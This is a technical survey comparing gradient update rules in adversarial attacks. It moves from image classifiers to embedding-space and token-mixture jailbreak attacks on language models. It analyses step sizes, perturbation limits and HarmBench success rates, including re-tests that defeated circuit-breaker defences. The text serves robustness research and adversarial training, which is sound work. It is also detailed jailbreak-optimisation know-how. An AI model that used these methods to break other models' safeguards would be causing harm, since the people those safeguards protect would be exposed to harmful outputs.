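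A preset schedule can shrink α too early or too late. Auto-PGD, introduced by Croce and Hein, decides during the run. It starts at 2ε and adds some momentum, then reviews its progress at set checkpoints. With a budget of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves α at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
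2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and it has found no better point since.

After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. The stalled run in the tilted valley shows why this can work. Bouncing between (0.504, 0.494) and (0.494, 0.504) never improves the loss, so the rule would cut α to 0.005. The next signed step would land on the valley floor at (0.499, 0.499), and about 100 more would bring both coordinates within 0.004 of the minimum. (It isn't usually this neat, since here the smaller step happens to match the distance to the floor.)

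Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed step sizes on robust image classifiers. On the models they studied most closely, seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100, all levelled off at a worse loss than Auto-PGD reached, even with 1,000 steps. In a wider test on 43 models with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step attacks on 32. Many of the exceptions were models whose defences hide or distort the gradient, and on these the very large fixed step of 2ε worked best.

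Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger on average than the best single fixed setting, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. The models kept 54.00% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed setting. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on ratios of logit differences made a much larger difference, lowering accuracy under Auto-PGD to 48.53%. Step halving may be useful mainly because testers don't have to find a good fixed setting for each model. Auto-PGD remains in use as part of the AutoAttack test suite, for example in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

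An attack can also estimate a suitable step from the gradients directly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, compare the slope along the signed direction before and after a step of size $\alpha_0$. If $v$ is the new slope divided by the old one, and the slope changes at a steady rate, it reaches zero at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}$$

If the slope falls to 60% of its old value after a step of 0.01, the best step is 0.025. In the stalled valley, the slope changes sign but keeps its size, so $v$ = −1 and the formula gives 0.005, the same result as halving the step.

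SORA uses this for adversarial training of image classifiers with one attack step per example, where both gradients are already available and the estimate takes almost no extra computation. A fixed step size in this setting can harm the model as well as the attack. The classifier can learn to resist perturbations of exactly the size used in training but remain vulnerable to smaller ones, and its accuracy under multi-step attacks can then fall to almost zero. To avoid this, SORA draws each coordinate's step at random between zero and a running estimate of $\alpha^*$. The same collapse may not occur in embedding-space training, where attacks usually take several steps.

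Most of these schedules derive the starting step from the perturbation limit ε. Without one, the attacker has to choose the starting step another way, for example by trying a few values on a handful of prompts and halving from the largest that makes progress.

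## How a limit on the perturbation changes the comparison

A perturbation limit sets the scale for α and determines where the attack can end up. Some update rules reach the best permitted point faster than others. This is easiest to see on a linear loss, because the permitted point with the lowest loss always lies on the boundary and has a simple formula.

### Boxes and balls

Suppose the gradient is (4, 1, −0.1, 0.01), as in earlier examples, and stays the same everywhere. Under a maximum-norm limit of ε = 1, the permitted region is a box. The loss is lowest at the corner (−1, −1, 1, −1), where it is 5.11 below its starting value. Signed steps of 0.1 reach this corner in ten rounds, since every coordinate must move the same distance. Norm-scaled steps with the same Euclidean length, 0.2, bring the first coordinate to the boundary in 6 rounds, but they need 21 rounds for the second, 207 for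 the third and about 2,060 for the last. Even so, the norm-scaled run achieves 88% of the possible decrease after ten rounds, because the slow coordinates barely affect the loss.

A Euclidean limit of 1 confines the perturbation to a ball, where the lowest loss is 4.12 below the start. Norm-scaled steps of 0.1 go straight to this minimum in ten rounds. Signed steps go to (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and stay there, because every step points along the same diagonal and projection only shrinks the vector back to length 1. The loss there is 2.56 below the start, or 62% of the possible decrease. This ratio equals the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector, so more rounds or a smaller α would not improve it.

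On a linear loss, plain and norm-scaled steps eventually find the best point in either the box or the ball, while signed steps generally find it only in the box. Their shortfall in the ball is often modest, since a signed run would still achieve about 80% of the largest possible decrease in the loss if the gradient's entries looked like Gaussian noise.

In a box, clipping also makes large plain steps behave like signed ones. With α = 1,000, the plain step in this example is (−4,000, −1,000, 100, −10), and clipping turns it into (−1, −1, 1, −1), the same result as a signed step of size 1.

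### Plain gradients inside a box

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked whether image attacks under a maximum-norm limit need the sign function at all. They compared three updates, written here with the plus signs usual for image attacks:

- Signed PGD: $\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}(\delta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g))$
- Plain PGD: $\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}(\delta + \alpha g)$
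- Hidden-variable PGD: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha g$, with $\delta = \operatorname{clip}(h)$

The paper's own proposal is a hidden-variable version, in which the attack computes $g$ at the clipped perturbation δ but adds it to an unclipped copy, $h$. The classifier receives only permitted images, even when $h$ exceeds the limit.

The hidden variable $h$ preserves information that clipping destroys. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels, and the first plain step would move one pixel by 10 levels and another by 100. Clipping reduces both changes to 8, which erases the fact that the second gradient was ten times as large. If the next step is −12 for both pixels, plain PGD takes both changes to −4. With $h$, the first pixel's stored value falls from 10 to −2 and the second's from 100 to 88, so the second pixel's change stays at 8.

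Because $h$ starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of all the gradients so far, much like momentum with a decay factor of 1. This accumulation can also make it slow to respond. For example, the second pixel would need seven more steps of −12 before it left the boundary.

The main experiment attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

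| Update | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels on the boundary after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Plain | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Hidden variable | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Signed PGD finished 1.35 points ahead of plain PGD, but the version with the hidden variable beat signed PGD by 0.31 points, or about 31 of the 10,000 test images. Signed PGD started from a random perturbation and the other two from zero, but this hardly affected the final result. When signed PGD also started from zero, it left the classifier with 43.27% accuracy.

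Some of the hidden variable's advantage may also come from tolerating longer steps. Starting from zero, it and plain PGD take the same first step if they use the same step size α. Their results after one step differ by three points, so Yang and colleagues must have chosen different step sizes. More pixels were on the boundary after that step with the hidden variable (34.5% against 24.2%), which suggests that its α was larger.

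How far the method avoids signs is also debatable. It removes the sign function from the update, but clipping gives each pixel on the boundary a final change of exactly ε or −ε, as a sign function scaled by ε would. Even in the hidden-variable attack, 70.6% of pixels end up on the boundary.

Yang and colleagues argue that signed steps work well because they change the perturbation more. They base this on a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, which gives an upper bound on how much one step can raise the loss. The bound grows with the size of the change in the perturbation. An upper bound can't establish their explanation, and their own measurements of later steps are evidence against it. In the seventh step, plain PGD changed the average pixel by 1.2 brightness levels, compared with 0.8 for signed PGD and 0.4 for the hidden-variable version. Plain PGD was nonetheless the weakest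 of the three attacks, and its large changes so late in the run seem to be mostly oscillation.

#### The step sizes they had to search

For signed PGD, Yang and colleagues tried seven step sizes: 0.2, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2 times ε. For the other two updates, they tried 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on past 30,000, because input gradients on images are very small.

With ε = 8/255, the range of α for signed steps runs from about 0.006 to 0.06. If someone removed the sign but kept α in that range, the perturbation would probably barely change, and they might conclude that the sign was essential. Reports that plain gradients fail are therefore hard to interpret unless they include a search over much larger step sizes. The sign makes α far easier to choose, because the right value is usually a modest fraction or multiple of ε, but it isn't necessary for a strong attack under a box constraint.

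#### Other models and longer attacks

The pattern mostly held across 19 combinations of classifier, dataset and limit, all with seven steps. The hidden-variable attack beat signed PGD in 17 and tied with it in two, and its largest lead was 1.15 points. Ordinary plain PGD beat signed PGD in four of the 19 but trailed by as much as 4.9 points elsewhere.

The lead shrank as the attack took more steps, and it largely disappeared at a small limit of 4/255. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with hidden-variable steps, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points. When attacks were transferred from undefended classifiers to other undefended models, the hidden variable improved success, for example from 54.5% to 59.4% on DenseNet-121. But in all four settings, signed PGD did slightly better on the model that supplied the gradients.

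The effect on adversarial training was much larger. A ResNet trained with five-step attacks had 29.3% robust accuracy when the attacks were signed and 44.7% when they used the hidden variable, though accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 84.4% to 76.4%. A 15-point gain is hard to explain by such a small difference in attack strength, and the signed training runs may have used a poor setting.

For embedding attacks, the hidden variable $h$ matters only if the perturbation is limited. Without clipping, $h$ and δ are always equal and the method is plain gradient descent. The paper therefore can't show whether signed steps are useful in an attack like that of Schwinn and colleagues, which sets no limit.

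### Limits measured against the length of an embedding

When language-model researchers do set a limit, it is often Euclidean and proportional to the length of a typical embedding. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used this kind of limit, following Xhonneux and colleagues, to train robust versions of GPT-2 Small. The limit for each token is

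$$\varepsilon = \rho \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert e_i \rVert_2$$

where the $e_i$ are the embeddings of the ordinary tokens in the current batch and ρ is 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1. A fixed number would mean different things in models with different embedding scales, while a percentage remains roughly comparable.

The attack starts each token's perturbation at a random point inside its ball. It then repeats the following ten times:

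1. It divides each token's gradient by that gradient's own length and moves the token's perturbation by 0.25ε in that direction.
2. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, it shrinks it back to length ε.

Ten steps of 0.25ε add up to 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the ball's 2ε diameter and leaves 0.5ε for changes of direction.

Per-token scaling suits these separate limits because all tokens reach the boundary at about the same time if their directions stay steady. If the attack scaled the whole perturbation at once, tokens with large gradients would soon reach their limits while others had barely moved.

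In Elimadi's tests, this attack raised next-token loss by 1.64 for a normally trained model and by 0.36 for the most robust model. An earlier attempt to train a model with one-step attacks failed. The model's loss was 1.20 under the attack used in training but 24.70 under the ten-step attack.

A relative limit also shows how long a signed step is. According to *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, the embedding values of a Llama-based reasoning model have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With 4,096 values per token, a typical embedding has a length of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28, so a 10% limit is about 0.128. A signed step with α = 0.001 moves the embedding by 0.064, which is half the limit, and a step with α = 0.002 uses all of it.

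#### A box around the vocabulary

*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) uses signed steps and clips each coordinate of the optimised embedding to within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean, with both statistics computed for that coordinate across the vocabulary. This limits the embedding's values, not its distance from an original token. The step size is 0.009. If the standard deviation is around 0.02, clipping at five standard deviations allows values up to 0.1 either side of the mean, so a coordinate can move from the mean to the limit in about 11 steps.

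The study used one 7-billion-parameter Llama model and counted an attack as successful if the output began with the target, avoided refusal phrases and was not too repetitive. The table shows success after different numbers of steps.

| Attacked vectors | Limit, in standard deviations | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 | 5 | 82% | 87% | 83% |
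| 100 | None | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 5 | 70% | 58% | 60% |
| 1 | None | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 20 | 73% | 90% | 95% |

With 40 or 100 vectors and no limit, success declined as the attack continued, and the box prevented most of the decline. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting, in which the model produces the target and then repeats itself. Signed steps probably lowered the loss but kept going into regions where low loss no longer meant useful output. A single vector has far fewer numbers to adjust, and the tight box restricted them too much.

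This small study tested only signed steps, so it can't show whether another update rule would have benefited as much. It does suggest that an attack can look unstable because it has no limit on the perturbation, even if its update rule is working as intended.

### Mixtures of tokens

Another kind of limit keeps the attack close to real text. The attack gives every vocabulary entry a weight at each position instead of changing embeddings directly, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The set of permitted weights is called the probability simplex. For a vocabulary of three tokens it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one real token.

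The gradient for each weight is the dot product of that token's embedding with the input gradient, so an attack can still compute all the gradients in one backward pass. But each position now has one weight per vocabulary entry, or 32,000 weights for Llama 2, instead of 4,096 embedding values.

#### Adding and projecting

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, take a gradient step on the weights and then project back to the simplex:

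$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\text{simplex}}(x - \alpha g)$$

The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the weights sum to 1. With weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), gradient (−1, 0, 1) and α = 0.3, the step gives (0.8, 0.3, −0.1). The projection then subtracts 0.05 from each entry and sets the negative result to zero, leaving (0.75, 0.25, 0). Projection therefore tends to eliminate tokens. In one example on the Falcon model, it cut the candidates from about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

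A further projection limits how mixed the weights can be. It uses the Gini index, $1 - \sum_i x_i^2$, which is 0 at a corner and largest when the weights are equal. The weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) have an index of 0.375. With a limit of 0.18, the projection would move them away from the even mixture (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0).

The main comparison was with GBDA, an older gradient attack that also optimises mixtures but represents them by unrestricted scores plus random noise. On the Vicuna 7B model, the new attack succeeded on 87% of prompts within 60 seconds, GBDA on 40% and the token search GCG on 83%. Both gradient attacks ran at about 29 steps per second, so the difference between them didn't come from extra steps. Geisler and colleagues credit most of that difference to how the new attack represents the mixture. The Gini limit mattered much less. Adding it to a version that could also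 vary the prompt's length lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01.

#### Multiplying instead

Exponentiated gradient descent, the method that Biswas and colleagues use, multiplies each weight by a factor and then divides by the total:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{-\eta g_j}}$$

Here η is the step size. The updated weights are always positive and sum to 1, so the attack needs no separate projection onto the simplex. With the same starting weights and gradient as before and η = 0.3, the updated weights are (0.60, 0.27, 0.13). The token that projection eliminated keeps some weight, which later steps can increase.

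Like plain gradient descent, this update minimises the linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty for moving, but it replaces the squared Euclidean distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The KL divergence makes sense for probabilities because Euclidean distance treats raising a weight from 0.001 to 0.002 the same as raising one from 0.500 to 0.501, even though the first change doubles the weight and the second hardly changes it.

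Biswas and colleagues prove that the method converges for small enough η if the loss is smooth, but the proof doesn't cover the version in their experiments, which replaces $g_i$ with Adam's rescaled average. They also describe the limit as a point of zero gradient, which can't be right in general because the best point on a simplex is often a corner where the gradient isn't zero.

#### What Adam and the sign do on a simplex

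Geisler and colleagues also replace the plain step with Adam in their experiments, which has a side effect for both methods. Only the differences between a position's gradient entries should matter, because its weights always add up to 1. If the gradient is (1, 2, 3), for instance, both plain updates move weight towards the first token. A signed step would subtract the same amount from every weight, and the projection would add it back. With the multiplicative update, dividing by the total cancels the signed step in the same way. Signed steps therefore change nothing when a position's entries share a sign, and otherwise they only divide the vocabulary into tokens to raise and tokens to lower.

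Adam's first step is almost the same as a signed step, so it has the same weakness. Later steps can differ between tokens depending on how consistent their gradients are, which may be why Adam still works well here.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps Geisler and colleagues' method but caps the Euclidean length of each position's gradient at 20, to stop very large gradients from distorting Adam's averages. With plain descent, the cap would mix plain and norm-scaled steps. But Adam rescales the capped gradients, so the cap mainly limits how long one extreme gradient affects later steps.

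### A pull towards the vocabulary

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, return to optimising embeddings directly but replace the hard limit with a penalty. They add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert e - \bar e \rVert_2^2$ to the loss for each attacked vector $e$, where $\bar e$ is the average embedding in the vocabulary. The plain update becomes

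$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\left(\nabla L + \lambda (e - \bar e)\right)$$

so the pull towards the average grows with distance. After the last step, the attack replaces each vector with the nearest real token's embedding.

The experiments use AdamW, whose weight decay shrinks each vector towards zero. They justify this by saying that the average embedding is close to zero and that the penalty and weight decay are effectively equivalent. The equivalence holds for plain descent but not for Adam. With λ = 0.05, their usual setting, and a coordinate 0.02 from the average, the pull under plain descent is 0.001, about three times the typical gradient entry of 0.00035 in the earlier Llama 2 example. Under AdamW, the pull is α times 0.001, while Adam's own step is up to α. A coordinate with a steady gradient would stop growing only at 1/λ = 20, about a thousand times the normal size. The same λ can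 therefore be a strong limit under plain descent and almost no limit under AdamW. Weight decay in AdamW probably acts mainly on coordinates whose gradients keep changing sign, since Adam's steps there are short.

The method also clips gradients, changes the step size during the run and adds a little noise to the starting vectors. Chacko and colleagues compared it with other attacks at 250 steps each. The group's baseline results appear again in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), so the table can combine both papers. It gives the share of 200 requests on which the final, real-token prompt passed two automated judges.

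| Model | Embedding attack, then rounding | Simplex PGD | Exponentiated gradient with Adam | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 38% |
| Vicuna | 19% | 29.5% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Mistral | 30% | 46% | 60% | 67% |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 25% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 52% |

The two newer methods got better results, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule. The group wrote its own version of simplex PGD because no public code existed. It used a step size of 0.01 for PGD and 0.1 for exponentiated gradient descent. These numbers aren't comparable, because PGD's step size scales the change added to a weight, while the other scales the change in the weight's logarithm.

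In a test without weight decay, regularised relaxation fell to 19.5% on Vicuna, almost the same as rounding an ordinary embedding attack, which suggests that nearly all the gain there depended on the decay. On Llama 2 it still reached 33%, which suggests that most of that gain came from something else, perhaps Adam, the schedule or the clipping.

### Why a low loss may not survive rounding

Rounding can undo an attack completely because the best mixture of tokens may be far from any token with a low loss. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with one-number embeddings, −1 and 1, and the loss is the square of the input. An even mixture gives an input of 0 and a loss of 0, but either token alone gives a loss of 1. Rounding therefore raises the loss from 0 to 1, whichever update rule found the minimum. In a real attack, rounding also changes every attacked position at once, and the model's later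 layers combine the errors.

This is hard to predict from the gradient, because the gradient is close to zero near a minimum and the nearest token is too far away for the linear approximation to hold.

Rounding undid the single-vector attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, usually returning the loss to its level before optimisation. To see why, the researchers evaluated points on the line between two successful vectors from separate runs. The loss stayed low near either end, so the vectors tolerated small changes, but after rounding, the loss was high along the whole line.

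They also tried adding random noise during the optimisation, to find a vector that would tolerate larger errors. The attack still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times that of the embedding values, but it failed once the vector was rounded. A vector can tolerate this noise without tolerating rounding, because in 4,096 dimensions the noise has a total length of about 12.8 but typically moves the vector by only 0.2 along any particular direction, while a rounding error can lie mostly along the few directions that matter. Rounding every 300 steps during the run didn't help either, since the loss jumped each time and the jumps didn't get smaller.

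Methods based on mixtures deal with this problem by checking real tokens throughout the run. After each step, Geisler and colleagues pick the highest-weighted token at every position, measure the loss of that prompt and keep the best one found. They report that a better prompt can still take many steps to appear. Biswas and colleagues found that the rounding error remained large even with the Gini limit, so they added a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position. The penalty is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.11 for 0.9, so it favours positions where one token has most of the weight. They also added an entropy term, which their longer paper describes as encouraging smoother distributions. Together the two terms made the largest weights much larger, presumably because the penalty outweighed the entropy term.

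Even successful tokens can change before they reach the model, because the attack has to turn them into text and the tokenizer may split that text differently. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* therefore converts its chosen tokens to text and then back to tokens.

A rule that best lowers the loss on continuous inputs may therefore be a poor choice for finding text. The embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on every individual prompt for Llama 2 when it passed vectors directly to the model, but the rounded version in the table had a success rate of 6%. That baseline may have been unnecessarily weak, because Biswas and colleagues list its step size as 0.1. If it used the original signed update, each step moved a token's vector by about 6.4, several times the length of a typical embedding, and left the vectors far from any real token before rounding.

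## Experiments that compare updates on language models

Schwinn and colleagues report in one sentence of the *Soft Prompt Threats* preprint that signed descent "proved to be the most stable" of the five rules they tried for embedding attacks. They used it for every experiment. The later conference version repeats the claim but leaves Adam off the list of rules they tried.

Neither version reports results for the rejected update rules or a search over step sizes, and neither defines stability. "Stability" may refer to tolerance of different step sizes, smooth descent or lasting success.

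Adam's removal from the list matters because a result for Adam would have been the most informative one to publish. All the published experiments use a constant α of 0.001. Neither version states whether Schwinn and colleagues also used that value when they tried the other rules, but if they did, most of the alternatives would have hardly moved the vectors. Adam is the exception, because its first step is almost a signed step.

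### What the signed attack achieved

Schwinn and colleagues used the same step size for every model and ran the attack for 100, 200 or 2,000 steps, depending on the model. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on every request for all five models in the main comparison, counting a request as a success if the attack worked at any of 20 checkpoints. It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG, which searches over tokens. Universal perturbations optimised on half of the requests also worked on 91.6% of the other half for Llama 2, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the two models hardened by circuit breaking.

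These results show that signed steps work well, but not that they work better than other update rules, because the experiments tested no other rule and a success rate of 100% would leave another rule no room to do better.

The attack needed only nine steps on average to produce the target response for a single request. Nine steps of 0.001 move each coordinate by at most 0.009. Most of a 200-step run therefore takes place after the target response first appears, and the final result depends on whether the attack keeps producing it.

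In a preprint, Schwinn and colleagues measured universal attacks at any checkpoint and at the final step. The table gives their results with 20 attacked vectors, tested on the same requests they used for optimisation.

| Model | Success at any checkpoint | Success at the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| LlamaGuard | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Mistral | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna | 97.7% | 71.2% |

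The gap was sometimes larger on new requests. When optimised on a quarter of the data and tested on the rest, the attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 99.0% of requests at some checkpoint but on only 66.9% at the end.

Part of the gap is automatic, since an attack with many chances always does at least as well as one with a single chance. But Schwinn and colleagues also state that perturbations from the last step were less successful than earlier ones. Some attacks did better with less training data, and they suspected this was because those runs had fewer steps. So if "stable" means that success lasts, their signed attack was not especially stable. Another rule might have been worse, or the decline might come from overfitting the target, which could happen with any rule.

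### The circuit-breaker re-test

Circuit breaking is a defence that retrains a model to divert its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. In 2024 its developers tested it with an embedding attack that used plain gradient descent. The attack succeeded in 15.7% of cases on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model, down from 92.1% and 80.4% without the defence.

Schwinn and Geisler re-tested both models later that year and found that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate (the step size α). They replaced its plain steps with the signed steps that Schwinn and colleagues had used in 2023, and started the optimisation from the embeddings of a different text. With these two changes, the attack succeeded in 57.2% and 51.7% of cases on the two models. When they also sampled several responses to each request and counted the request as a success if any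 response succeeded, the success rate reached 100% on both. They did not tune any settings.

This result is convincing evidence that the defence's reported robustness was too high, because a single attack that works on every request is enough to show that, but it is much weaker evidence about the sign function.

Nafis, in *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, an undated preprint, repeated the original and modified attacks on the Mistral model. The two differ in more than the update rule:

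| Setting | Original attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Plain | Signed |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Starting text | 20 tokens | A different text of more than 30 tokens |
| Number of steps | 500 | 1,000 |
| Loss at which the attack stops early | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Responses per request | 1 | 20 |
| Attack success rate | 18.3% | 52.8% |

The new starting text could explain part of the improvement. Schwinn and colleagues saw no considerable effect from the choice of starting text on ordinary models. But on the hardened models, they report that starting from one repeated character, as the original attack did, often made the model repeat that character in its response. Some of the original attack's failures may therefore have been runs that reached the target and then produced repetitive text, which a better update rule would not have fixed. The new text is also longer,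 so the attack has more vectors to adjust.

The lower stopping loss also matters. If the loss is an average over the target tokens, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 95%, and a loss of 0.001 to 99.9%. The modified attack therefore continues long after the original would have stopped. Plain descent would make slow progress in this extra time, because its steps shrink as the target becomes likely.

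Using the same step size for both updates is probably the most serious problem with crediting the sign for the result. Both models use 4,096 numbers per embedding, so a signed step on twenty vectors covers a distance of 0.286. If the gradient has length 1, a plain step with the same α of 0.001 covers only 0.001, and all 500 plain steps together cover at most 0.5, which is less than two signed steps cover. The plain attack would need an α of 0.286 to match the length of one signed step.

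The original attack may have moved too little, which would fit Schwinn and Geisler's finding that it was sensitive to its learning rate. If so, the re-test mainly shows how much easier it is to choose α for signed steps, which is an advantage when a tester has no time to tune. The re-test doesn't show whether plain descent would have done as well with a suitable α. Nafis reports no run that combines plain steps with the new starting text, or signed steps with the old one.

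Nafis's preprint doesn't explain how the 20 responses per request count towards the 52.8%. That figure is close to the 57.2% that Schwinn and Geisler found before they counted repeated samples, so it is probably the share of all responses that were harmful. Nafis also checked the judge, a language model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. It was wrong in 3 of 50 cases for the original attack and 40 of 250 for the modified one. Even if all the errors for the modified attack were false successes, its success rate would still be about 37%, twice that of the original, so the improvement is real, although its cause is unclear.

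### One signed step against one norm-scaled step

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, although it addresses a different problem. To avoid the backward pass, which takes up much of an attack's time, Ciosek and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the input gradient from the model's internal activations. They also ran each attack with exact gradients to measure how much the prediction reduces accuracy, and those runs allow a direct comparison between update rules.

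The experiments used the open models Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 3 4B. The attack adds a limited perturbation to the embeddings of the request itself and raises the logit of a target token instead of lowering the cross-entropy of a whole response. Removing requests that the model already answered without an attack left 294 of the 320 HarmBench requests for Qwen 2.5 and 280 for Llama 2.

The table shows attack success rates with exact gradients, with 95% ranges in brackets.

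| Attack | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One norm-scaled step | 9.7% (6.5–13.3) | 6.1% (3.4–9.2) | 10.0% (6.8–13.6) |
| One signed step | 12.6% (9.0–16.5) | 24.5% (19.7–29.3) | 18.6% (14.3–23.2) |
| One signed step from a random start | 11.0% (7.8–14.6) | 22.8% (18.0–27.6) | 18.6% (14.0–23.2) |
| Two PGD steps | 16.5% (12.3–20.7) | 31.0% (25.9–36.4) | 39.3% (33.6–45.0) |
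| Five PGD steps | 32.4% (27.2–37.9) | 59.9% (54.1–65.4) | 41.4% (35.7–47.1) |
| Ten PGD steps | 35.6% (30.4–41.1) | 72.1% (67.0–77.2) | 49.3% (43.6–55.0) |

The signed step succeeded more often than the norm-scaled step on every model. It succeeded four times as often on Qwen 2.5, and the difference was also clear on Llama 2. On Qwen 3 the difference was only 2.9 points and the ranges overlap, so it could be chance. The ranges come from resampling the requests 10,000 times, and they cover only the uncertainty about which requests were in the test. Both attacks were tested on the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more precise than comparing two separate ranges.

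Starting from a random point made no clear difference to the signed step on any of the three models.

Taking more steps helped much more than choosing the better update rule. On Llama 2, the signed step beat the norm-scaled one by 8.6 points, while ten PGD steps beat one signed step by 30.7 points. The PGD attacks seem to use signed steps, since two of the candidate step sizes are 0.001 and 0.002, which are typical distances for a single coordinate. Ciosek and colleagues report no norm-scaled attack with several steps. This is a serious gap, because embedding attacks normally take many steps, and a norm-scaled attack might match a signed one once it can recompute its gradient.

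More steps also take more time. On Qwen 3, the attack with one signed step processed 5.1 requests per second and succeeded 0.65 times per second. With ten PGD steps, it processed 0.5 requests per second and succeeded 0.18 times per second. The extra steps are better for a tester who wants to know whether a particular request can break the model, but someone who needs as many adversarial examples as possible for training may prefer the single step.

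#### The perturbation limits did not match

When an attack takes only one step, the perturbation limit determines the step's length, so a fair comparison depends on that limit. Ciosek and colleagues limited the maximum norm for the signed attacks and the Euclidean norm for the norm-scaled attack. They searched for the two limits separately, trying values from 0.001 to 0.02 for the maximum norm and from 0.25 to 5 for the Euclidean norm.

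The search ranges are reasonable. Qwen 2.5 3B uses 2,048 numbers per embedding, so a 20-token request has 40,960 coordinates. Over the range of candidates, a signed step on such a request has a Euclidean length between 0.2 and 4.0, close to the range for the norm-scaled step. But the search could still select very different step lengths for the two rules.

Ciosek and colleagues also chose the limits that gave the most successful attacks per second with predicted gradients, and then used the same limits with exact gradients. The exact-gradient attacks in the table therefore ran with settings not tuned for them.

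This may have hurt the norm-scaled attack more. A follow-up experiment on Qwen 2.5 used a Euclidean limit of 0.25 and had the same success rate with exact gradients as the main comparison, 6.1%, so the main comparison probably used 0.25 too. That is the smallest value in the search, and exact gradients might have worked better with a longer step. The appendix doesn't give the signed attack's final limit. If it was 0.005, a middle value from an earlier stage of tuning, the signed step on a 20-token request would have been about 1.0 long, four times as long as the norm-scaled step.

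This calculation is uncertain because it assumes that the Euclidean limit applies to the whole request. The paper describes the limit as a ball around the embedding sequence, which supports that reading. If the limit applied to each token separately, the lengths would be 0.25 for the norm-scaled step and 0.23 for a signed step of 0.005, so the two steps would be almost equal in length. Step length could therefore explain most of the signed step's advantage on Qwen 2.5 or almost none of it.

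#### A case where the signed step did worse

Ciosek and colleagues repeated the test on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, with 50 requests per model. With exact gradients, the signed step succeeded 3 times on Qwen 3, 11 times on Qwen 2.5 and 3 times on Llama 2, compared with 0, 4 and 0 times for the norm-scaled step. The signed step did better, as it did on HarmBench, but the counts are too small to estimate the size of the difference well. The paper gives a range of 0% to 0% for the attacks that never succeeded, because resampling a list of failures produces only failures. But an attack with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 50 times about one time in thirteen.

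With predicted gradients, the norm-scaled step overtook the signed step in one case. On Qwen 2.5 with JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 4% for the signed step. On HarmBench, the signed step stayed ahead on all three models with predicted gradients too.

The follow-up experiment on Qwen 2.5 gives a stranger result. It kept the norm-scaled rule and the limit of 0.25 and changed only the source of the gradient:

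| Gradient used on HarmBench | Cosine with the exact gradient | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 6.1% |
| Predicted, after training on HarmBench | 0.39 | 12.6% |
| Predicted, after training on JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 20.7% |

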